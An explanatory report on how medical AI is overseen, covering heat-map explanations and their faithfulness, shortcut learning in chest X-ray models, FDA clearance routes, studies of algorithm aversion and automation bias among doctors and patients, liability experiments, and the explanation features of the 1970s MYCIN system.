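# Tolerance of machine error and the choice of AI oversight methods in medicine

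## What oversight of medical AI involves and what an explanation can be

Oversight of medical AI is how manufacturers, regulators and hospitals check that software for diagnosis or treatment works safely, before and after it reaches patients. For example, a hospital might buy a program that flags chest X-rays that may show pneumonia. The program will make mistakes, as radiologists do, and the hospital has to decide how to catch them.

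One option is to require an explanation with every answer. A hypothesis for why regulators might favour this, which may be only partly true, is that people tolerate fewer errors from a machine than from a person doing the same task, and that this double standard leads regulators in medicine and the life sciences to demand explanations from AI. Under this hypothesis, the explanations regulators accept satisfy people without showing how the system reached its answer.

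### The methods on offer

The hospital can choose among six methods or combine them.

- An explanation can accompany each answer. For X-rays it usually takes the form of a heat map, which colours each part of the image according to its share in the answer.
- Under human review, a doctor must check or approve the program's output before it takes effect.
- Accuracy testing before sale measures how often the program is right on X-rays with known diagnoses. The usual figures are sensitivity (the share of true cases it catches) and specificity (the share of non-cases it correctly clears).
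- A trial of patient outcomes compares patients whose doctors use the program with patients whose doctors do not, and records how each group fares.
- A confidence threshold makes use of the score behind each answer. Where the score lies too close to the dividing line between "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", the case goes to a doctor.
- Monitoring in use means that staff keep measuring the program's results after installation, so that they notice if accuracy drops.

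These methods can give very different results on the same program. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two models on X-rays from one American hospital and then ran them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the models flagged were false alarms, so a warning about individual errors would have been useful. In Hanoi, 56.6% of one model's flags were wrong. Keeping only the half in which the model was most confident, with scores furthest from the cutoff, reduced that to 42.1%. Keeping the half whose heat maps concentrated most on the chest reduced it to 50.3%.

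The thresholds carried over badly, though. At Stanford the same model's sensitivity for oedema, or fluid in the lungs, fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, even though it was still fairly good at ranking X-rays with oedema above those without it. A hospital that kept the original threshold and did no monitoring would have missed nearly every case.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does some of the checking before the hospital buys a device. The FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* explains that the route depends on the device's risk. For a device of low to moderate risk that resembles one already on the market, the maker files a 510(k) notification, and the FDA judges whether the new device is "substantially equivalent" to the old one. If no similar device exists, the maker files a De Novo request. High-risk devices need premarket approval, for which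 the maker must show that the device is safe and effective without relying on a comparison with another device. The FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* describes this as the most stringent type of submission.

Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 authorisations of AI devices up to the end of 2025. Of these, 1,376 (96.2%) came through 510(k), 37 through De Novo and 17 through premarket approval. The legal test for nearly every AI device on the American market was therefore whether it was similar enough to an earlier device. A 510(k) review still covers safety and performance, but it includes clinical data only "as appropriate", so a hospital cannot assume that anyone has tested a cleared device on patients like its own.

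### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model's output depended on, and plausible if it matches what a human expert expects to see. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for distinguishing the two after finding that researchers working on language software often conflated them. Heat maps and many other explanations can be plausible without being faithful because they are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after the model has given its answer. That method is not guaranteed to reflect how the model produced the answer.

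In an invented example, a manufacturer trains its pneumonia model on X-rays from a referral hospital and an outpatient clinic. The referral hospital treats very sick patients, and its technicians place a metal marker in the upper corner of every image. The clinic sees little pneumonia and uses no marker. The marker therefore predicts pneumonia well in the training data, and the model learns to rely on it instead of the lungs. A shortcut is a feature like this marker, which predicts the answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. The model then labels a new patient's X-ray "pneumonia", and the doctor opens the heat map.

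A faithful map highlights the marker and leaves the lungs dark. This looks implausible to the doctor, since nobody diagnoses pneumonia from a piece of metal, but it is useful because it reveals that the model relies on the marker and that no hospital should use it.

A different method might produce a heat map that colours the lower right lung, where pneumonia would be, and the doctor might then accept the diagnosis. The map would be plausible but unfaithful if the method responded largely to edges and other patterns in the image, as some do. *RoentMod* (2025), a paper on synthetic chest X-rays, cites findings that heat maps can stay nearly identical after researchers randomise a model's internal weights. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when people make serious decisions believing it is true.

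A map can also fail on both counts, for instance if it highlights the patient's collarbone. The doctor is then right to distrust the model, but for the wrong reason. An engineer who cropped out the collarbones and retrained the model would leave the shortcut in place.

No map of this model can be both faithful and plausible, because the model relies on markers in the images, which are not medical evidence. The manufacturer would first have to change the model, perhaps by cutting the markers out of the training images, until its answers depended on the cloudy patch in the lung. A faithful map would then colour that patch, as the doctor expects.

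But a doctor who sees a map that highlights the lung cannot tell whether it comes from the repaired model or is an unfaithful map of the old one, since the two may look identical. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in tests of faithfulness, because people rate an explanation by its plausibility. A better check is to paint over the marker, run the model again and see whether the answer changes.

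Some real models closely resemble the invented one. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did. Their networks identified the source hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from each, helped by a metal token in the corner. Ranking the X-rays for likelihood of pneumonia by hospital alone scored 0.861 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pneumonia model scored 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from a third hospital system.

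Zech and colleagues also found that parts of the image outside the corner could identify the hospital. When they divided images into 49 regions, about 36 on average were each enough to identify it with near certainty. A model could therefore pick up traces of the scanner from the lung area. A faithful heat map would then colour the lungs, because heat maps show where the evidence came from but not what it was.

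Heat maps can reveal a shortcut when it is a visible object. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) demonstrates this in a controlled test with a white square added to the corner of car pictures. The resulting model was 98% accurate with the square and 63% accurate without it, and one heat-map method peaked on that corner in every marked image. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found the same in models built the way other researchers had built theirs. Heat maps often highlighted the markers that show the left or right side of the body. When the team swapped these markers between COVID-positive and COVID-negative images, the predicted odds of COVID-19 shifted more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

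An alarming picture can also be misleading. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) located a component of an image network that concentrated on corner text in 62% of 200 chest X-rays. When they disabled that component in a version trained for diagnosis, only 5% of the diagnoses changed, and they changed about as often in images where the component had ignored the corner. They infer that other components carry the same information, but the result fits equally well with the simpler explanation that the diagnoses never depended much on the text.

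Numerical explanations can also mislead doctors. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) studied models that fill in a substitute value when a patient lacks a brain scan or a spinal fluid test. Between 12% and 23% of the credit in the explanations went to tests that the model had no results for. That credit is accurate in the sense that the substitute value did enter the calculation, but a doctor who takes it for evidence about the patient is misled.

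Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg think strictly faithful explanations will probably never exist, and ask instead when an explanation is faithful enough for its use. Even that depends on how faithfulness is measured. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that three established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

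### How people err with a machine's advice

The value of human review depends on how well the reviewer weighs the AI's advice. Algorithm aversion means giving an algorithm's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants, especially after seeing it err. Automation bias means following a machine's advice when other available information shows it is wrong. It can lead to errors of omission, as when a doctor overlooks a tumour because the program did not mark it, or errors of commission, as when a doctor accepts a mark on healthy tissue.

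The two sound like opposite temperaments, but one person can easily show both. Researchers measure the pull of advice with a ratio, which Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, write as

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

A pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, then sees the program's figure of 60% and settles on 46%. The pathologist has moved 6 of the 20 percentage points towards the program's figure, giving the advice a weight of 0.3. That is about the average for advice in general, according to the research that Rosbach and colleagues review, while family doctors who used AI to assess cancer risk averaged about 0.54. A doctor who always moves exactly halfway will move too little when the program is right and the doctor is wrong, and too far when the program is wrong and the slide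 shows the error.

Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate tumour cells first without help and then, at least two weeks later, with AI advice. The experts performed better overall with the advice, but they abandoned a correct first judgement because of wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. Experienced staff relied on the AI less, which protects them from its errors but may also reduce how much they benefit from it.

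Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured both over-reliance on algorithms and resistance to them in the same people, using a military targeting task. Each person identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The 236 West Point cadets who took part showed better calibrated trust in the algorithm than members of the public of similar age and education. The task is far from medicine, but cancer-care staff interviewed for *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* described both tendencies among their colleagues. One spoke of reviewers who "just buy the AI's decision", and others of clinicians who resist such support even when it works. The size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable, according to the *International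 AI Safety Report 2026*. A rate measured in one clinic is therefore a poor guide to the rate in another.

### Four claims and the evidence that would test them

The hypothesis about regulators is that people tolerate less error from machines than from doctors, that regulators therefore ask for explanations, and that safety suffers because regulators judge those explanations by their plausibility.

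Researchers can test the claim that people tolerate less error from machines than from doctors by asking people what error rate they would accept from each on the same task. A stricter limit for the machine supports the claim. Equal limits count against it, and so does a gap that closes once people learn how often doctors err. A general preference for human doctors is weak evidence, since patients may want a doctor for company or to have someone to hold responsible.

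It is harder to show that public attitudes shaped regulation, because that requires evidence of regulators' motives. Consultation papers in which officials cite distrust of machine error as their reason for requiring explanations would be good evidence. Rules based on other grounds, such as a patient's right to contest a decision, would be evidence against the link, as would a regulator that authorises devices on accuracy data alone. The belief that explanations cure aversion does exist in medicine. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer*, a clinical review, recommends better explainability as a remedy. Regulators could have had the same motive, but the review does not show that they acted on it.

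The evidence regulators accept should show whether they settle for plausible explanations. The claim that they do gains support if a regulator accepts a heat map because doctors find it sensible, when nobody has tested it against the model's behaviour. The claim loses support wherever a regulator requires such a test, or sets explanations aside and asks for measured performance.

Explanations would harm safety if doctors who see them accept more wrong advice than doctors who see only the answer, or if a hospital relies on them and drops a check that works better. Explanations can also expose a dangerous model before it reaches patients. DeGrave and colleagues describe one such case, and they argue that explainable AI should be a condition of clinical use, partly because some shortcuts also work at a new hospital, so testing there doesn't reveal them.

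Even an unfaithful explanation might help. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text program that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. The highlights never reflect the program's reasoning, but users would make fewer mistakes because highlighted punctuation would alert them to wrong answers. Proving that an explanation is unfaithful therefore doesn't show whether it harms patients, which can only be determined by counting errors or outcomes.

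## How much error people allow a machine

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from forecasting experiments outside medicine. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies with 2,367 people. In three of them, participants acted as business school admissions officers and predicted how well real applicants later did. In the other two, they estimated how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data. Participants first saw the model's results, a human forecaster's results, both or neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's next forecasts or a person's. In most of the studies, that person was the participant.

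People made 15% to 29% more error than the model on the applicants and 90% to 97% more on the airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model perform, and so had seen its errors, chose it less often than participants who had not. Even among those who had seen the model outperform the human, the effect was clear in three of the four studies that could test for it.

Confidence ratings followed the same pattern. In the first study, people who had seen no results trusted the model more than themselves, giving it an average of 3.04 out of 5 and themselves 2.70. People who had seen the model's results gave it only 2.49. People who had seen only their own results gave themselves 2.47, but the difference from 2.70 was not statistically significant.

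A double standard is about how much error people would accept from a machine, but these experiments measure only how quickly people give up on one.

### Asking for a number

On the first day that staff at Bispebjerg-Frederiksberg Hospital in Copenhagen used an AI program for diagnosing knee osteoarthritis, it misclassified the first patient. The team had spent almost a year planning for the program, and its members were surprised at how sceptical they became. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes the poll that followed. At a morning meeting in February 2022, the team asked radiology staff what error rate they would accept from human readers diagnosing knee osteoarthritis, and then what rate they would accept from AI. The average answers from 44 people were 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI.

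By that standard, the department should not have been using the program, which had an error rate of 13% when researchers tested it on outside data. But trained people doing the same task disagreed with experts in 10% to 14% of cases, so many of them would also have exceeded the limit the staff set for humans.

The poll is weak evidence. The question about AI always came second, and people who had just given one number may have felt prompted to give a different one. Secretaries and administrators voted alongside radiologists, and the app did not record which job each voter held. The team also excluded one person who would have accepted an error rate of 30% from humans and 80% from AI. That person may well have misread the question, but including the answer changes the averages to 11.7% for humans and 8.4% for AI, and the gap is no longer statistically significant by the usual standard (working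 from the published figures, p rises from 0.002 to about 0.07).

A larger survey from Sweden had similar results. For *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026) posted questionnaires to random samples of 500 doctors and 500 other adults. Replies came from 45% of the doctors and 31% of the other adults. The questionnaire described three tasks, stated how well humans do them, and asked how many cases an AI should be allowed to get wrong. In one task, a nurse deciding which patients with chest pain need referral correctly refers 84 of every 100 true emergencies. Doctors wanted an AI to refer 95, and the public wanted all 100. The nurse also refers 66 of every 100 patients who do not need referral, and both groups wanted the AI to refer no more than 50. Responses were similar for the other two tasks, which involved sore throats and detecting heart attacks from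 an ECG.

The respondents knew the nurse's record when they answered, so ignorance of human error cannot explain their strictness. However, the researchers did not ask what the nurse ought to achieve. Someone who reads that nurses miss 16 emergencies in 100 may think that is too many for anybody, and might have set the nurse's target at 95 as well. The survey shows that people want AI to improve on present care, which is close to a double standard, but it does not show that they would set a lower target for nurses.

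The public's standard is also hard to meet. In the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, a statement about the survey, Arvidsson notes that a program can easily catch every serious illness by labeling everyone sick. Lowering a program's threshold catches more emergencies but also causes more false alarms. The respondents wanted fewer missed emergencies and fewer false alarms, which requires a more accurate program.

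### The Danish experiment

Surveys record what people say they would accept, but Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, tested what doctors do with a machine's answer. Late in 2025 they recruited 372 primary care doctors from about a fifth of Denmark's clinics. Each doctor read six invented cases of patients who might have a urinary tract infection, estimated the probability of infection and decided whether to prescribe antibiotics. The doctor then received a result, positive or negative, and made both judgments again. Doctors routinely face this choice in practice, because antibiotics help only against bacteria and a laboratory culture takes two to four days.

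The researchers randomly assigned some doctors to get the result from a urine dipstick, a cheap strip test that doctors use routinely. The others got it from a hypothetical AI tool that predicts the laboratory culture result from the patient's records and the dipstick. The researchers gave both groups the same accuracy figures, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%, and asked the AI group to assume that the tool had clinical approval.

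If both results are equally accurate, they should change a doctor's mind by the same amount. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives that amount. For example, a doctor might start with a probability of 50% for each of 100 patients.

- Of the 50 with an infection, 40 test positive and 10 test negative.
- Of the 50 without one, 20 test positive and 30 test negative.

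So 60 patients test positive, and 40 of them are infected, which is 67%. Another 40 test negative, and 10 of them are infected, which is 25%. The general form is

odds after the result = odds before × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio says how much more common the result is in infected than in uninfected patients. It is 0.80 / 0.40 = 2 for a positive result and 0.20 / 0.60 = 1/3 for a negative one. Even odds become 2 to 1 or 1 to 3, and these are the same 67% and 25%. The negative result should move the doctor further (25 points against 17) because this test misses few infections but raises many false alarms.

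Doctors who saw a dipstick result changed their estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average. Doctors who saw the AI result changed theirs by 7.6 points (41%) less. Much of the difference came from doctors who ignored the tool. In the AI group, 34.1% of doctors changed their estimates by less than three points in most of their cases, compared with 6.7% in the dipstick group.

Doctors who used the tool responded to a positive AI result as strongly as others did to a positive dipstick, but they responded too weakly to a negative one. Across the whole AI group, a negative result shifted doctors' log odds by 0.55 times as much as Bayes' rule requires, compared with 1.12 times for the dipstick. At these rates, a doctor who started at a probability of 50% would end up at about 35% after a negative AI result and 23% after a negative dipstick, when the correct figure is 25%.

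This affected treatment. After a negative result, doctors in the AI group prescribed antibiotics 31% more often than doctors in the dipstick group, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). There is stronger evidence that they were less likely to drop a planned prescription after a negative result, by 15 percentage points (p = 0.037). Prescribing after positive results did not differ significantly. If the tool were really as accurate as stated, distrusting it would mean more antibiotics for patients whose results suggested no infection.

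This study is good evidence of algorithm aversion in doctors, but it compares a machine with a dipstick, not with a human judge, so it can't show that doctors would forgive a colleague an error they would hold against software. Unfamiliarity may also explain much of the result. Doctors learn in training that a negative result on this dipstick helps to rule out infection, but they had learned no similar rule for the tool, so an unfamiliar blood test might have fared just as badly.

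### Evidence against a general aversion

Several experiments have found no aversion to algorithms, or a preference for them. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This does not necessarily conflict with the 2015 forecasting studies, because participants there also had more confidence in the model until they saw its results. People may become averse to an algorithm only after they see it make a mistake, as in Copenhagen.

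*Patients' Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health Care* cites a survey by Longoni and Bonezzi in which 26% of people signed up for a diagnosis by AI and 40% for one by a health care provider. Most preferred the human provider even when that meant a higher risk of misdiagnosis.

Patients with a serious condition may care less about who decides. Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield surveyed newsletter readers of the Macular Society, a British charity, for *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions, made by AI* (2026). Most of the 181 people who finished the survey had macular disease, which damages central vision and often requires repeated eye scans. They ranked 13 ways of handling a scan. On average, the error rate accounted for 34.4% of their preferences, a second check for 33.6%, speed for 21.1%, and whether a human or an AI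 read the scan first for 10.9%. They strongly disliked having no second check, but they valued an AI checker almost as highly as a human one.

These patients clearly had no general objection to AI, but the study could not have detected a double standard. Its method assumes that each factor affects people independently, whereas a double standard means that a 10% error rate counts more against an AI than against a person. The participants were also volunteers, more than half of those who started did not finish, and those who said they knew the most about AI were the least keen on an AI checker.

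Apparent aversion to algorithms is sometimes reluctance to take anyone's advice. In an aircraft-identification task that Kahn and colleagues gave to West Point cadets and members of the public, both groups rejected an algorithm's correct advice far more often than they followed its wrong advice. The public rejected correct advice in 45.1% of trials and followed wrong advice in 9.0%, compared with 44.4% and 3.9% for the cadets. But people who simply felt sure of their first answer also count as averse by this measure, and neither group treated human advisers any better. The public switched answers in 12.1% of trials with an AI adviser and 11.1% with a human one, a difference that could be due to chance.

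There is therefore some evidence of a double standard, but it is incomplete. People seem to want more from a medical machine than current care provides, and they lose confidence quickly when they see it fail. But none of these studies has yet shown, with a sound design, that a large group of patients or doctors would set a stricter error limit for an AI than for a human doing the same medical task.

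### Whether a stricter limit is reasonable

Even if people do hold machines to a stricter standard than doctors, this may be reasonable, because a machine's errors can repeat in a way that a doctor's usually do not. Suppose that a group of doctors and a program each read X-rays from 1,000 patients with pneumonia, and each misses 50. The doctors' misses are scattered, because one doctor was tired and another was in a hurry. The program's misses may all be X-rays taken on a portable machine, for example. If so, the program will miss similar patients in every hospital that has installed it, and running it again will not help. Most AI devices on the American market are "locked", as Lenskjold and colleagues point out, so they give the same answer to the same image on day 100 as on day one and cannot learn from a mistake as a doctor would.

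But 50 patients went untreated in both cases. A consistent fault is also easier to find than scattered mistakes, and the manufacturer can correct it everywhere at once. The fact that a program repeats its errors is a strong reason to test it separately on different kinds of patients and to keep monitoring it, but a weaker reason to demand a lower average error rate.

The case for a safety margin is stronger when nobody knows what the error rate will be. One of the chest X-ray models that Chapagai and colleagues tested missed nearly every case of oedema once it moved to Stanford. A doctor who changes hospitals is unlikely to get that much worse overnight. It is sensible to want a margin from a program that scored well elsewhere, but there is less reason for one once a hospital has measured the program on its own patients.

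A second argument is that it is hard to assign blame for an error when nobody can tell how a program reached its answer. If the cause is unclear, it is hard to establish whether the doctor was negligent in relying on the program or the developer was negligent in testing it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a review of legal and ethical work, treats this as one of the main legal problems in the field. Radiologists disagree about who should be responsible. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited by *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to carry legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

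A patient who cannot find anyone to hold responsible has a real grievance. A stricter error limit would only reduce the number of such patients, and rules on compensation would do more for those who remained. Denmark's scheme for medical injuries does not assign responsibility to individual health professionals, and malpractice suits there are very rare. When Huang and colleagues asked doctors what they had considered when deciding whether to use the AI result, none mentioned liability.

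Some philosophers reject special standards for AI. *The Allure of Simplicity* describes their view that accuracy matters more than explainability and that medicine should judge AI by the same evidence as any other intervention. Doctors prescribe lithium, for example, without fully understanding how it works, because trials show that it is effective. A new drug normally must go through clinical trials, while nearly all AI devices in the United States reach the market through their similarity to an earlier device. Treating AI like drugs would therefore mean fewer demands for explanations but much more testing, although the argument is sometimes taken as a plea for leniency.

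Strict limits on machine error can also harm patients. Suppose a triage program caught 90 of every 100 emergencies and raised no more false alarms than the nurse in the Swedish survey. Doctors and the public would both reject it under their stated limits. A clinic that followed those limits and kept relying on the nurse would miss 16 emergencies in 100 instead of 10. Lenskjold and colleagues go further and ask whether a department short of radiologists might reasonably accept a program slightly worse than its staff if that freed them for harder cases. They conclude that the acceptable error rate for AI should not necessarily be lower than for humans.

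On balance, a stricter limit on error makes sense when a program's performance in a given hospital is unknown, but it is much harder to defend once the program has produced good results there.

### What people want in return for trust

If public distrust of machines leads regulators to require explanations, one would expect people at least to want explanations. The largest recent study of what Americans want from medical AI did not cover this. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) showed 3,000 adults pairs of imaginary clinic visits in which an AI diagnosed a rash from a photograph. The visits varied at random in six respects, and each person chose one visit from each of six pairs.

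| Feature of the visit | Change in the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| AI better than a specialist, compared with worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner, compared with worse | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | +18.4 |
| AI trained on representative data, compared with no information | +11.9 |
| FDA approval | +11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a prestigious American hospital | +11.1 |
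| Certification by the local hospital | +7.8 |

Bracic and colleagues' conclusion that performance mattered most depends on starting from a low baseline, a program worse than a general practitioner. Going from the level of a general practitioner to better than a specialist added 13.4 points, less than having a clinician in the room did. The safest reading is that people care about both performance and a clinician's presence, and somewhat less about official approval.

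*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, a survey experiment, used a different method and found a slightly different order. Telling people that an AI device had regulatory approval multiplied the odds that they intended to use it by 1.73. High performance, compared with low, multiplied the odds by 1.59, and oversight by a health professional multiplied them by 1.47. The uncertainty ranges around these figures overlap heavily, so the ranking means little, but all three clearly helped.

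The best evidence that explanations matter to patients comes from Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*. In five experiments with 2,699 people, they found that people resist medical AI for two reasons. People feel they don't understand how an algorithm decides, and they wrongly believe they understand how a doctor decides. A patient may feel sure they know how a dermatologist recognises skin cancer but be unable to describe it. Demanding that AI be as understandable as a doctor therefore means comparing it with an understanding of doctors that patients only think they have.

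Without an explanation, people were less willing to use the algorithm than the doctor, by 0.57 points on a seven-point scale. A short explanation reduced the gap to 0.01 points. It increased people's sense of understanding, which a plausible but unfaithful explanation could also do.

Explanations have less effect in some other settings. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time of day, with a bonus for accuracy. Some of them saw graphs of how the model used each factor. The model adds up the separate effects of the factors, so the graphs represented it accurately. Among participants who had to decide whether to rely on the model, 63.9% of those who saw the graphs relied on it, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't see them, a difference that could easily be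 due to chance. Letting participants adjust the model's forecast by up to 50 bicycles had a much larger effect, raising the share who relied on it from 51.1% to 73.9%.

Explanations may still improve accuracy a little, since Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 people to detect an effect of transparency as small as the one they saw. Explanations may also matter more in medicine, where decisions are harder to understand than bicycle rentals. Still, people with money at stake cared more about being able to change the answer than about seeing where it came from. In a hospital, the nearest equivalent is human review, where a doctor can overrule the program.

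Doctors are more likely than these volunteers to ask for transparency. In the Danish experiment, those who complained that they could not see how the tool worked were more likely to ignore it. This doesn't prove that an explanation would have persuaded them to use it, since someone who already distrusts a tool can easily give its opacity as the reason.

The second part of the same experiment shows a risk in giving doctors what they ask for. Huang and colleagues showed doctors an AI result together with a dipstick result, and told some of them that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account. For these doctors, the dipstick added no information, but they counted it again. When both results were positive, they prescribed almost twice as often as when they saw an equally accurate positive AI result alone. More than 75% still thought it important to see the dipstick separately. *Factors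 influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of studies with clinicians, likewise finds that explanations have mixed effects and sometimes make wrong advice more persuasive.

As a guide for regulators, these findings support involving a clinician, proof of performance and official approval at least as much as they support explanations, but they are not evidence of what motivates regulators.

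### Judging doctors who overrule the software

Public attitudes can also shape oversight through the courts. If jurors distrusted machines, a doctor who harmed a patient by following an AI's advice would face a greater risk of liability than one who did so by ignoring it. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this with 2,000 American adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* Each participant read one of four stories in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation of standard or non-standard treatment, and the patient was harmed.

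Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults and extended it to 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, whereas American courts use juries. The case concerned the chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

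The Americans rated a doctor who accepted the AI's advice to use the standard dose 5.45, and one who rejected it 4.74. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, they rated accepting (5.16) and rejecting (5.03) nearly the same. German doctors also rated rejecting standard advice lower (5.31) than accepting it (6.03).

Part of that penalty is for departing from standard care, whatever the AI recommended. In two of the four stories, the patient received a non-standard dose. The Americans rated the doctor more favorably when the AI had recommended that dose (5.16) than when the doctor had chosen it against the AI's advice (4.74). The AI's recommendation made an unusual treatment look more reasonable to them, so they did not hold AI to a harsher standard in every setting.

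Those studies concern cancer drugs, and evidence on radiologists is less direct. Madanay (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 American adults to imagine a lung cancer scan. When the radiologist advised less testing than the AI did, 47.9% chose to follow the radiologist, compared with 63% when no AI was involved. Participants also rated that radiologist lower. Neither measure fell when the radiologist advised more testing than the AI did. These are patients' opinions, formed before anyone knew who was right, and a court might judge the radiologist differently.

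Both lines of research bear on human review, which patients value and which depends on doctors being willing to overrule the program. A radiologist who dismisses an AI's false alarm is doing the reviewer's job but risks losing the patient's confidence. Ordering the extra scan is easier, so a hospital that relies on its radiologists to filter out false alarms may find that many still lead to extra scans.

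## MYCIN and the 1981 survey of doctors' demands

The demand for explanations is older than the opaque image models now used on X-rays. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on antibiotics, first for blood infections and later for meningitis. Doctors often have to start treating these infections before the laboratory has identified the bacterium, so the program had to work from incomplete evidence and recommend drugs that would cover the most likely causes.

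MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted of about 450 if-then rules, which the team wrote with specialists, and about 1,000 facts in tables, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the builders' own retrospective. Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, give an example that amounts to this:

> If the organism is gram-negative and round, then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*.

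"Gram-negative" describes how a bacterium reacts to a standard dye, and *Neisseria* is a group that includes one cause of meningitis. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a measure of how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold. Specialists set these numbers by judgement. Rough values were good enough because the program's advice changed little when the team varied them.

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the bacterium, and looked up the rules that could settle it. The conditions of those rules became new goals, with rules of their own. When the program needed a fact from the doctor, such as a test result, it displayed a question. A consultation usually took 50 or 60 questions.

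### How WHY and HOW worked

In a consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce, MYCIN had established that the bacterium was gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. Question 15 was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor could type WHY instead of answering.

The program then printed Rule 037, which had prompted the question. Under this rule, if a bacterium with those three properties did not come from a hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. The printout separated the three conditions already met from the one not yet settled. Typing WHY again moved one level up, to Rule 003, which uses the family to help identify the bacterium.

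The HOW command traced a condition on the printout back to its source. When the doctor used it on the bacterium's need for oxygen, the program printed the two conclusions of Rule 027: 0.8 for growth with or without oxygen, and 0.2 for growth only without it. For the dye test, the program cited the doctor's answer to question 11.

Both commands relied on a record called the history tree, which held every goal the program had pursued, the rules it had tried for each goal, and whether each rule had succeeded. WHY moved up the tree and HOW moved down it, while templates translated the rules from code into English. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* traces the feature to a debugging command that displayed the current rule in code. The team realised that an English version would help doctors too.

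### Faithful explanations without the medical reasons

MYCIN's explanations were faithful by construction because they listed the rules that had produced the conclusion. Heat maps do not guarantee this. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, contrasted explanations generated from a program's code with text that a programmer writes in advance. An explanation generated from the code stays consistent with it, whereas a programmer can change the code and forget to change the text. This consistency is also an argument for models that are interpretable by construction.

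The guarantee covered only MYCIN's rules. The explanation routines did not read the code that decided which rule to try next. Programmers had written a description of that code into the routines, and this description could become outdated, just as Swartout's prepared text could.

A trace also left out the medical reasons behind the rules, which was a larger gap. Clancey found how much was missing when he tried to turn MYCIN into a teaching program for medical students, as he describes in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982). For example, the program contained a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight, but not the reason for it, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and can blacken the permanent teeth.

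Knowing the reason for a rule matters most in unusual cases, because it lets an expert judge when to break the rule. Suppose a six-year-old has a life-threatening infection and tetracycline is the only suitable drug available. To weigh the drug's harm against the child's life, a doctor has to know that the rule against giving tetracycline to young children is there to protect their teeth.

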